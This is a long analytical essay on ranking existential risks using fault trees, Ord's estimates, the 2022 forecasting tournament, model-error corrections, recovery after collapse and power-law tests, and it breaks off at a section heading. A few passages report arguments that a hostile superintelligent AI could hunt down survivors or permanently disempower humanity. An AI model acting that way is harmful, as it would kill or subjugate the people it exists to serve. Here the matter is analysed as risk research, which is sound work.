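Engineers use *fault trees* for systems that can fail in several ways. A fault tree starts from the failure and works backwards to its causes through "and" and "or" branches. If a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails 1 time in 100, the tree gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. That figure is right only if the failures are independent. If a power cut that happens 1 time in 1,000 disables both safeguards, the true figure is at least 1 in 1,000. *Bayesian networks* account for such dependence by recording how the probability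 of each event depends on the others. The modeller has to supply a probability for every combination of causes. Beard and colleagues rate Bayesian networks well above fault trees for handling uncertainty, but as of 2020 they knew of no direct application to existential risk.

The best-rated methods use large scientific models, such as models of climate, pandemics or asteroid orbits, which specialists adapt to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe. Even these are weaker on extreme outcomes. Most climate models, for example, aim to describe the likely range of warming, so when one projects a catastrophe, scientists can disagree about whether the result reflects a real danger or a flaw in the model.

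### Expert judgement and Ord's table

Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion unsupported by a specific model, data or analytical argument. Many sciences accept opinion as evidence, but people tend to be overconfident, and few of those who published estimates had tested how well their confidence matched their accuracy on other questions.

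Experts' estimates also depend on how the interviewer asks the question. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that this could ever happen. He then asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. After that, they gave useful estimates that agreed reasonably well. Only one expert still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop the disease in time.

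Taking the median of many opinions cancels out some individual errors, but not the ones everybody shares. It can also distort a ranking that combines several survey answers, because multiplying the medians can give a different result from multiplying each expert's answers and then taking the median. If three experts put the chance of superintelligent AI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 90%, 10% and 50% respectively, both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives 25%. But the experts' own figures for extinction by this route are 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%.

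Ord's *The Precipice* contains the best-known estimates from a single person. It gives the chance that each source of risk will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. Ord intended the figures to show only the right order of magnitude and warned readers not to treat them as precise or completely objective.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
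| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

"Other human-caused risks" include permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, and microbes that space missions might bring back from other planets. "Unaligned AI" roughly means AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, but the boundary is unclear. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird asks whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate also covers people who deliberately misuse AI that obeys them. If it doesn't, Ord's estimate for all AI risk should be higher.

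Ord thought that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size would not change the table's broad ordering. If the 1 in 50 for "other human-caused risks" were three times too high and the 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war three times too low, the corrected figures would be about 0.7% and 0.3%, so "other human-caused risks" and everything above it would still rank above nuclear war. The order within that top group could change, though, since AI at a third of Ord's figure would tie with engineered pandemics.

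Aird finds a margin of error of only a factor of three surprisingly confident and suggests, half in jest, that the estimates might be off by a factor of 10 to 50. Nuclear war could rank above engineered pandemics if its estimate were ten times too low and the estimate for pandemics ten times too high. Some critics also think particular estimates are too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the philosopher David Thorstad's objections to the figures for climate change and engineered pandemics. A 2008 survey of specialists gave a similar total to Ord's, 19% for extinction by 2100, but it also collected subjective judgements, so the agreement is only weak support.

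### The 2022 tournament

The most ambitious attempt to improve on one person's judgement was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts in fields connected with existential risk. The others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods.

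The participants made forecasts alone and then refined them in teams, over four stages. They wrote out their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good ones. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then, so the institute used *reciprocal scoring* for long-range questions. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer those predictions came. The idea is that people who predict others' forecasts well may also forecast events well. Some evidence supports this for short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it holds over decades.

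The headline medians appear in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. Superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. Hadshar's account breaks down the superforecasters' medians by hazard:

| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
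| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% |

The two figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that open discussion of the subject might spread dangerous information.

The superforecasters' estimates rank nuclear weapons first for catastrophe and AI first for extinction, so real hazards can switch places as hazards A and B do. They thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but their extinction figure for AI is 18% of their catastrophe figure, compared with about 2% for nuclear weapons. Natural pathogens drop further than nuclear weapons, from third for catastrophe to last for extinction.

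The extinction column adds up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% for all causes. The participants may have been allowing for hazards that are not on the list, but the gap could also arise because the institute asked about the total separately, and the medians for individual risks needn't add up to the median for the total.

The two groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts' median was 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction by 2100, about six and eight times the superforecasters' figures. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument. The teams argued about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive by 2100 and whether it could kill everyone. Doubters said the logistics would be extremely hard and an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of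 people in remote places. Others replied that an AI might use engineered diseases or technologies not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once.

There are reasons to favor either group. Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risks, with a median of 0.088% for AI extinction among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts (only five people). The superforecasters scored higher than the experts, but they did so by predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. Beard and colleagues also report that superforecasters' accuracy drops considerably on questions more than a year ahead. The experts know more about AI, but people who already fear a technology may be more likely to study its dangers.

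*The Extinction Tournament* puts Ord's estimate of total risk at sixteen times the superforecasters'. This overstates the disagreement a little, because Ord's number covers every kind of existential catastrophe and runs to 2120. Ord and the superforecasters are close on nuclear war, at 0.1% and 0.074%, but Ord's estimates are about 26 times theirs for AI and about 330 times theirs for engineered pandemics. Ord therefore ranks engineered pandemics far above nuclear war, while the superforecasters rank them below it.

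### AI forecasts since 2022

Karger and colleagues published their paper in 2025, but its forecasts come from the tournament, which closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. AI has advanced quickly since then. Both groups underestimated its progress, but the early results favour the experts. According to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to a set of AI advances that then happened, and experts had given them 24.6%. These results are evidence about how fast AI improves, but they don't settle the other half of the argument, which was about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

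Readers can use the participants' answers to adjust these estimates for faster AI progress. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. It defined this as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or to transform the economy as much as that would. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the experts.

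Someone who held both of the superforecasters' median estimates, a 0.225% risk overall and a 1% risk if such AI arrives by 2070, could give it at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by then, because 22.5% of 1% is 0.225%. Anyone who now thinks it is very likely to arrive by then should start from about 1%, even if they share the superforecasters' other doubts. That would make the risk of extinction from AI about 13 times the risk from nuclear weapons, instead of five times. If the estimate for catastrophe rose by the same proportion, AI would rank above nuclear weapons there too, at more than 9%, but nobody asked for a catastrophe estimate that assumed such AI would arrive.

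Larger surveys of AI researchers have found more concern, though the results depend on how the question is worded. In a survey published in 2024 of 2,778 AI researchers, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The median answer was therefore at least 10% with the wording that produced the higher figure, and below 10% with the wording that produced the lower one.

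The published estimates for AI that Hadshar lists differ by a factor of 20,000, from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%, both for the period to 2120. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that policymakers shouldn't use forecasts like these. That is a fair objection to treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement. But it also accepts that governments must set priorities, and notes that they don't worry much about alien invasion. They can ignore that risk only because they think an invasion very unlikely, so they are relying on a rough probability even if nobody writes it down.

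### When the argument may be wrong

Very small probabilities have a problem of their own. Suppose a careful report finds that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of disaster *if the report's argument is sound*. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

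where X is the catastrophe and A now means that the argument is sound (it has nothing to do with hazard A). Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's own figure. Ord and colleagues use a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which gives about 1 in a million. In both cases nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

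A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in an argument is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. An argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or its calculations contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

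If the report's argument contains an error, the true risk could be slightly lower than its figure of 1 in a billion, but it could also be much higher. Doubt about the argument therefore raises the probability when the estimate is very low and reduces it when the estimate is very high.

A second argument helps if it could not fail for the same reason as the first. Physicists who assess particle colliders can appeal to theory, and also to the fact that cosmic rays have long caused more energetic collisions without disaster. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk of catastrophe when both are flawed is the same 1 in 10,000, model error adds only 1 in 10 billion, and the original estimate of 1 in a billion is about right again.

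This correction affects the ranking mainly near the bottom of the list. Ord's table includes one hazard at 1 in a billion, and allowing for error could easily raise that a hundredfold, to 1 in 10 million. The hazard would still be thousands of times less likely than nuclear war. Adding 1 in 10 million to an estimate of 10% makes no visible difference. Large estimates can also be badly wrong, but they may be much too high or much too low.

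### Why the most feared risks are the hardest to analyse

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has noticed that the risks at the top of lists like Ord's are also the hardest to study. He suggests that when people first hear of a new danger, it may be reasonable to give it about a 10% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe by default. About nine times out of ten, careful study would then leave them less worried. Researchers have climate models they can test and evidence from earlier changes in temperature, so worry about climate change can fall. Worry about misaligned AI stays near where it started because the evidence consists of loose analogies, abstract arguments, and observations of systems that may be very unlike later ones.

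A simplified example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose ten dangers are each given a 10% probability at first, and people can study only five of them. Each of those five has a 90% chance of turning out to be nearly harmless and a 10% chance of turning out to be nearly certain to be fatal. There is a 59% chance that all five turn out to be nearly harmless. The other five then fill the top of the ranking, although nobody has learned anything new about them.

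Garfinkel doesn't conclude that it is irrational to put AI first. If a 10% chance is the best estimate anyone can make, people should act on it, even if they expect that learning more would probably lower it. But the observation does show how much depends on the starting estimate. Someone who starts at 50% will want strong evidence of safety, and someone who starts at 0.1% will want strong evidence of danger. Neither has been able to get that evidence on AI, which may be why the tournament's two sides barely changed their estimates after four months of discussion.

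Ranking hazards by noisy estimates also tends to put overestimated ones at the top. If ten hazards each have a true probability of 0.1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is too high. The top hazard will therefore almost certainly be listed at 0.3%. If some estimates could be wrong by a factor of 100 and others only by a factor of two, the top hazard will usually come from the first group.

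Statisticians correct for noise in a set of estimates by moving each one towards a common starting value, and they move the noisiest ones furthest. An estimate doesn't need this correction if the person who made it already allowed for their own ignorance, but few published estimates come with enough explanation to tell.

### Testing a ranking

Errors of this size could change the ranking. Hazard A has a direct existential risk of 0.2%, and B has 0.1%, so A would fall below B if its estimate were more than double the true value. B would also overtake A if its probability of occurring were above 20% instead of 10%, or if its probability of non-recovery were above 2% instead of 1%. Ord allows for errors of a factor of three in his own figures, which would be enough to reverse the order.

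The ranking by expected deaths is sturdier, since A would need a probability above 1% to overtake B.

Varying one estimate at a time can miss the effect of several being wrong at once. Suppose each hazard's probability is equally likely to be right, three times too high or three times too low, and the errors are independent. There are then nine equally likely combinations. A has the higher direct existential risk in six of them, so ranking A above B on that measure is right two-thirds of the time. B has the higher expected deaths in eight of the nine.

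A published ranking could report confidence alongside probability with little extra work. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, which states how likely something is and, separately, how confident it is in that judgement. A ranking would then list hazard A at 0.2% and hazard B at 0.1%, with low confidence in which is more likely.

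## Comparing likelier, less severe catastrophes with extinction

Hazard B is fifty times as likely as hazard A and would almost certainly leave a civilisation behind. The direct harm B would do is one reason to give it at least as much attention as A, and the small chance that humanity would never recover from it is another. New evidence about recovery would affect only the second reason.

The direct-harm ground doesn't depend on the distant future. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, reviews the usual hazards and finds that nearly all of them could strike soon, so most work against them also protects people alive now. The few exceptions include the eventual collision of the Milky Way with the Andromeda galaxy. Baum thinks people should care about the far future but doubts that most do. In one study he cites, people discounted lives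 saved a century from now by 8% a year, which makes about 2,200 lives then worth one life today. People with preferences like that will rank hazards mainly by near-term deaths, and B's expected deaths are five times A's.

The non-recovery argument is more contentious, because its proponents have to persuade people who already care about the future and see extinction as the threat to it.

### The break-even point

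Let p be the probability of a lesser catastrophe and q its non-recovery probability. It then contributes p × q to existential risk. If e is the probability of an event that kills everyone outright, the lesser catastrophe contributes more when

p × q > e, or equivalently q > e ÷ p.

For B and A, e ÷ p is 0.2% ÷ 10%, so the two are equal when B's non-recovery probability is 2%. More generally, a catastrophe R times as likely as extinction outranks it if the catastrophe's non-recovery probability is above 1/R. This break-even is 10% for a catastrophe ten times as likely as extinction and 0.1% for one a thousand times as likely.

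This treats permanent collapse as equal in severity to extinction. If collapse were half as bad, B would need a q of 4%. The weight given to the future makes no difference here, because it multiplies both sides.

Toby Ord used a version of this reasoning for many of the risks in his table, including nuclear war and supervolcanoes. His working assumption was that civilisation was something like ten times as likely to collapse as humanity was to go extinct directly, and that it would recover from a collapse 90% of the time. Ten times 10% is one, so collapse adds as much risk as direct extinction does, and the total doubles:

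total = e × (1 + R × q) = e × (1 + 10 × 0.1) = 2e.

His 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war therefore consists of roughly 1 in 2,000 for direct extinction and 1 in 2,000 for a lasting collapse. The rule's result depends heavily on the chance of recovery. The total is 1.1 times the direct risk if that chance is 99%, and six times if it is 50%.

### Why civilisation might not recover

Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, explains why the funder Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) worked on lesser catastrophes as well as extinction. He calls an event that kills hundreds of millions of people "level 1" and one that ends humanity "level 2". He assumes for the sake of argument that the long-term future matters overwhelmingly, which would seem to favour focusing on level 2. He still concludes that the two levels carry roughly similar total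 risks, with the possible exception of AI.

Beckstead's argument begins with how little anyone knows about progress. Science, technology, democracy and tolerance have advanced at an unprecedented rate over the last few centuries, and historians don't agree on why. Beckstead asked some of them. David Christian thought something like industrialisation was more or less inevitable once a species could pass knowledge down the generations. Joel Mokyr thought it depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which nobody would ever have built computers or made antibiotics. If Mokyr is right, a catastrophe that destroyed this culture might end progress permanently.

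History offers little reassurance because it contains so few comparable catastrophes. By Beckstead's figures, the 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed at most 5% of the world's population. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it struck in the 1340s, before rapid progress began. He compares humanity to someone looking after a sapling who knows almost nothing about saplings and has to guess whether it will still become a great redwood after losing 40% of its branches.

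He also describes specific ways recovery could fail. Science might stall for decades if a disaster hit the few regions that do most of it. An authoritarian regime might take hold in the meantime and make itself permanent, or survivors might burn the remaining fossil fuels before finding a replacement. A catastrophe might also have benefits, such as serving as a warning or delaying dangerous technologies until people were wiser. Beckstead thinks these benefits are smaller than the harms, partly because warnings tend to be specific. People often cite the 1918 influenza as a reason to prepare for pandemics, but it did much less to make them prepare for nuclear war. He admits he can't fully justify this judgement.

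The argument gives good reason to think q is above zero. But to break even, q must be above a particular number, and Beckstead gives no figures for q or R. If a disaster is a thousand times as likely as extinction, that number is 0.1%, and ignorance alone might justify a q that high. A q of 10% is much harder to justify that way, especially since Beckstead himself thinks recovery is significantly more likely than not.

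### Whether the survivors would die out

In research for the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez examined how likely each of three catastrophes was to lead to extinction within about a generation. Few people have worked on this question, and 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that she may have spent more time on it than anyone.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
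|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | none | exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

In the first case, the survivors would at first live on the food left in shops and stockpiles. Rodriguez expects these supplies to keep some people alive for between one and ten years, which gives them time to learn to farm, hunt and fish. Between 1 and 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, at least 50 million farmers would remain.

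She takes seriously the history of explorers who starved where local people lived well. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. This is a real worry for city dwellers, but less so for farmers who stay on land they know.

Rodriguez also calculates the chance of extinction if 8 million people survive in separate groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out. With 800 groups of 10,000, the chance that all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it is 45%, but she doesn't find it plausible that groups so large would each have a 99% chance of dying out.

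The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez points out that extinction is more likely if they are not. If there were a 5% chance of a winter or disease that no group could survive, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, no matter how many groups there were. The minimum size of a viable group is also uncertain. Rodriguez uses 100 to 1,000 people, whereas *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates from 150 to 40,000. If the minimum were 40,000, groups of 10,000 would have to find each other and merge to be viable.

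Even if Rodriguez's judgements are right, they are not estimates of q, because she deliberately leaves out a second catastrophe, centuries of stagnation, and permanent dystopia. Hazard B leaves 7.2 billion survivors, far more than even her mildest case, so almost all of its 1% non-recovery probability would have to come from the possibilities she leaves out.

### Putting numbers on direct extinction

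Vasco Grilo turned Rodriguez's verbal judgements into percentages and combined them with forecasts from the website Metaculus of how many people each hazard might kill this century. He also guessed how often each hazard would damage infrastructure or the climate. He estimated that after a loss of 10% to 95% of the population, the chance of extinction would be 0.04% with neither kind of damage and about 2% with both. After a loss of more than 95%, his estimates were 25% with neither and 55% with both.

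| Hazard | Chance of losing 10–95% of people | Chance of losing over 95% | Extinction risk from the smaller losses | Extinction risk from the larger losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.40% | 7.20% | 0.016% | 2.78% |
| Nuclear war | 9.22% | 0.38% | 0.081% | 0.166% |
| Synthetic biology | 8.74% | 0.86% | 0.004% | 0.217% |
| Climate change and geoengineering | 1.58% | 0.016% | 0.005% | 0.006% |

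The smaller losses account for about a third of the risk in these two bands for nuclear war, but less than 2% for synthetic biology, because Grilo assumed that an engineered disease would not damage buildings or the climate. So whether the lesser catastrophes matter depends largely on the guess about accompanying damage.

Several problems cast doubt on the exact figures. Grilo's 0.3% total for nuclear war includes 0.05 percentage points from outcomes in which fewer than 10% of people die. He gives those outcomes a probability of 90%, so most of them must be centuries with no nuclear war at all. The average of 25% for losses above 95% also looks high, since Rodriguez thinks extinction fairly unlikely even after a loss of 99.99%. It is probably high because Grilo joined her estimates with straight lines. The forecasts are also inconsistent. They imply a 2.84% risk of extinction from AI, but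 forecasters asked directly about the total put the risk from all causes at only 1.77%.

### Regaining agriculture and industry

Baum and colleagues look much further ahead. They ask whether survivors would keep or regain agriculture, and then whether they would regain industry.

Baum and colleagues think it much more likely than not that agriculture would eventually return after a catastrophe that ended it. Survivors would have libraries, memories of farming, and crops far more productive than those available to the first farmers. Depleted soil and phosphorus would make farming harder, and the climate might too. Humans have had roughly their present mental abilities for at least 250,000 years, yet they developed agriculture only in the last 10,000, during an unusually stable warm period. There have been three such periods in the last 300,000 years, and people developed farming in only one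 of them. A population that failed to restart agriculture soon might therefore have to wait a very long time.

Baum and colleagues are less confident about industry, which has started from scratch only once, in Britain. The Romans and the Chinese had advanced agricultural societies with large trading networks and never industrialised. Earlier generations would also have burned the most accessible coal and oil. But survivors could use water power and salvage metal from ruined cities, and they would know from the ruins that industry was possible. Baum and colleagues' tentative sketch, which has no numbers, shows regaining industry as about as likely as never regaining it.

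Ord is more hopeful. He thinks civilisation would re-emerge more easily and quickly the second time, even with depleted resources. A critic replies that old blueprints can take people only as far as the previous civilisation got, and that many would be useless in changed conditions. Computers, for example, might need a very different design in a world without cheap plastics.

If permanent loss of industry is the main way in which recovery fails, q has two parts:

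q = chance that industry is lost worldwide × chance that it never returns.

If industry had even odds of returning after a worldwide collapse, B would reach its 2% break-even with a 4% chance of causing that collapse. That seems too high for a pandemic. Most of the experts Rodriguez spoke to thought it exceedingly unlikely that food, water and power systems would all fail worldwide even if half of humanity died, provided that infrastructure and the climate were undamaged. B kills only a tenth of humanity. However, another expert said that some specialists expect economic collapse if 40% of people are dead or not working, and a disease that killed 10% could keep many more than that at home. A 4% chance is easier to believe for a nuclear war that killed the same number, because bombs destroy infrastructure and soot can ruin harvests.

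### Recovery may not be enough

A civilisation could recover everything it had and still have worse prospects than before. Some people who focus on the long-term future therefore think that the right comparison is between the chances of eventually flourishing with and without the catastrophe. As a fraction of the loss from extinction, the loss from a lesser catastrophe is then

1 − P(flourishing | catastrophe) ÷ P(flourishing).

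Suppose civilisation must get through 200 dangerous years to reach safety, each year carries a 0.2% risk of collapse, and a collapse during this period is final. Its chance of reaching safety is 0.998^200, or 67%. A civilisation that has already collapsed once and rebuilt with fewer resources might need 400 years, which would lower its chance to 45%. The first collapse would then have reduced the chance of reaching safety by a third as much as extinction would have, even though recovery was certain.

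These numbers are invented, and the effect can disappear with different ones. There would be no loss if the second civilisation also took 200 years, or if it had learned to keep the yearly risk at 0.1%. But because the effect is possible, someone can be very confident about recovery and still think lesser catastrophes do serious lasting damage.

Extinction might not be final either. One critic of Ord's estimates argues that another intelligent species would probably evolve after a nuclear war or an eruption that killed all humans. If this took 132 million years on average, and the Earth stayed habitable for another billion, the chance that it never happened would be e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. That would make human extinction from these causes far less serious. However, the 132-million-year average is twice the 66 million years between the extinction of the dinosaurs and the present, so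 it rests on a single case. If the true average were 10 billion years, the chance of no successor would be about 90%.

### The break-even for real hazards

The superforecasters' medians from the 2022 tournament give a rough idea of R for real hazards. Subtracting their median probability of extinction from their median probability of catastrophe approximates the chance of a catastrophe that stops short of extinction.

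| Hazard | Catastrophe without extinction | Extinction | Break-even non-recovery probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.75% | 0.38% | 22% |
| Nuclear weapons | 3.93% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.79% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1.00% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

The table supports Beckstead's exception for AI. A lesser AI catastrophe would need a 22% chance of being permanent to matter as much as extinction by AI. Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on why AI might differ: people in stocked bunkers could survive most disasters, but a hostile superintelligent AI could seek them out. (Permanent disempowerment by AI could kill few people and so would not show up in these figures.)

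If less severe natural pandemics each had a 1 in 500 chance of causing permanent damage, they would matter as much in total to the long-term future as the pandemics that would kill everyone. Nobody has evidence good enough to rule out a chance that high, so people who care about the long-term future have no strong reason to concentrate on extinction-level pandemics. The same is largely true of nuclear war. If the chance of never recovering from a collapse is 10%, as Ord estimates, the less severe nuclear catastrophes would matter as much in total as those that cause extinction if about a fifth of them led to a collapse.

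Counting lesser catastrophes could also change the order of the hazards. If q were the same for nuclear weapons and AI, nuclear weapons would overtake AI in total existential risk once q exceeded 14%. Most of the arguments here support a value well below that, so AI still ranks first on these forecasts. The disagreement about lesser catastrophes therefore matters more for which nuclear wars and pandemics people should try to prevent than for whether AI ranks first.

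### Slow and uncertain hazards

Some hazards get little attention because they don't look like single events. Kuhlemann (2019), in *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, argues that "sexy" risks attract resources and airtime while people neglect "unsexy" ones, play them down, or describe them as something else. Unsexy risks are complex and develop gradually, and she thinks they may be far more urgent than some or all of the sexy ones. Her leading example is overpopulation.

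She could be right under the break-even formula. A slow process with a 50% chance of doing great damage this century would match hazard A if that damage had only a 0.4% chance of being permanent. Her point about bias is a reason to re-examine neglected hazards, but it doesn't establish how serious they are, because people may also neglect a problem for being smaller.

Climate change is the most debated case. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that great uncertainty about its effects strengthens the case for calling it a global catastrophic risk. He defines such a risk as a hazard with a more than trivial probability of exceeding some threshold of severity. A wider range of possible severities is more likely to extend above that threshold. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to exclude climate change from the category.

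This reasoning works for hazards whose expected severity is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is the death of 10% of humanity. A hazard certain to kill 1% never reaches it, while one with a 5% chance of killing 20% has the same expected deaths and a 5% chance of reaching it. The effect reverses when expected severity is above the threshold. A hazard certain to kill 12% always reaches it, while one with an even chance of killing 24% or nobody reaches it only half the time.

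Baum also objects to definitions that exclude a hazard whenever survival is possible. Ord observed that even after 20°C of warming, people could tolerate the heat in some coastal and high-altitude areas. Baum answers that those areas might lack good soil or reliable rain, and that people might fail to adapt even where they could. He makes a similar point about nuclear winter, for which early models showed cooling of up to 35°C and later ones show around 10°C. In moderate cases of either warming or cooling, a global catastrophe would depend on a complicated chain of famine, disease and conflict, so it is inconsistent to treat one as a credible threat and dismiss the other as speculation. Baum leaves open how large the risk from climate change is, so his argument supports including it among existential risks but does not establish where it ranks.

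### The case for studying extremes

The physicist Adrian Kent thinks people pay too little attention to the worst outcomes. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined claims that a new particle collider was safe. One team had calculated that the chance of its destroying the Earth over ten years was less than 1 in 50 million, and had called this a safe and stringent bound. Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 deaths. No government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. (As he stresses, the figure is an upper bound, and the true risk may be zero.)

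Kent argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number of people, because societies are usually averse to risk. British rules on nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing the risk until the chance of serious harm to a small group was below 1 in a million a year. Applying the same standard to all of humanity gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year. More broadly, he recommends studying unlikely but truly catastrophic outcomes, such as extreme climate change, and not only likelier, less damaging ones.

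That is a strong argument against ignoring small probabilities, but it doesn't by itself put extinction ahead of lesser disasters, since B ranks above A on Kent's own measure, expected deaths. A strong enough aversion to large losses could reverse the order. B is fifty times as likely as A and kills a tenth as many people, so A ranks first only if a disaster with ten times the deaths is more than fifty times as bad.

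Kent also suggests counting future lives. If a population of 10 billion, each living 100 years, would otherwise last a billion years, the loss would be 10^17 lives. The present death toll then hardly matters, and the order of A and B again depends on whether B's probability of non-recovery is above 2%.

### The heavy-tail test

A single hazard can produce disasters of many sizes, which raises the same question about which sizes to worry about. If deaths follow a power law, the chance that an event kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−α), where α is an exponent unrelated to Greaves's threshold. Each tenfold increase in deaths divides this probability by 10^α, so the expected deaths from each tenfold band of sizes are 10^(1−α) times those from the band below. The largest events therefore account for most of the expected deaths when α is less than 1, and smaller events do when α is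 more than 1.

Here is how expected deaths divide among four bands, ignoring events below the first:

| Deaths per event | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 to 8 million | 2% | 25% | 69% |
| 8 million to 80 million | 7% | 25% | 22% |
| 80 million to 800 million | 22% | 25% | 7% |
| 800 million to 8 billion | 69% | 25% | 2% |

Estimating α from the historical record is difficult. The standard error is about α divided by the square root of the number of events. With 25 events and a best estimate of 1, the 95% range is about 0.6 to 1.4, which covers both answers. The death tolls are also uncertain. For example, Beckstead gives a range of 15 to 65 million for the First World War.

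Forecasts are another way to apply the test to wars and pandemics. In the figures Grilo used, the chance that nuclear war kills more than 10% of people is about 9.6%, and the chance that it kills more than 95% is 0.38%. The probability falls by a factor of 25 while the deaths rise by a factor of 9.5, which implies that α is log 25 ÷ log 9.5, or about 1.4. The same calculation gives 1.1 for synthetic biology and 0.13 for AI. On these forecasts, smaller disasters account for most of the expected deaths from nuclear war, the largest disasters account for most of those from AI, and engineered pandemics are close to the dividing line. These results are sensitive to the forecasts, though. If the chance of the worst nuclear wars were three times as high, α would fall to 0.94 and the conclusion about nuclear war would change.

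The test must also change when the aim is to reduce existential risk, because the chance of non-recovery rises with the death toll. If that chance, q, grows in proportion to x^β, each tenfold band of death tolls contributes 10^(β−α) times as much existential risk as the one below, so the largest events contribute the most whenever β is greater than α. Rodriguez's judgements suggest a steep rise, with extinction very unlikely until nearly everyone is dead. In Grilo's figures for nuclear war, losses of 10–95% of the population account for about thirteen times as many expected deaths as losses above 95%, if every size within each band is equally likely. But losses above 95% contribute twice as much to the risk of extinction.

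## Counting the ways one risk triggers or worsens another

Hazard C's main effect is to make A and B more likely, which none of the calculations so far include. They consider each hazard separately, and C has come last in every ranking because it kills relatively few people and cannot end humanity by itself.

Considering hazards one at a time works well if they are unrelated. But linked hazards can occur together far more often than unrelated hazards with the same individual probabilities, just as safeguards that depend on the same power supply can fail together.

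### Four kinds of link

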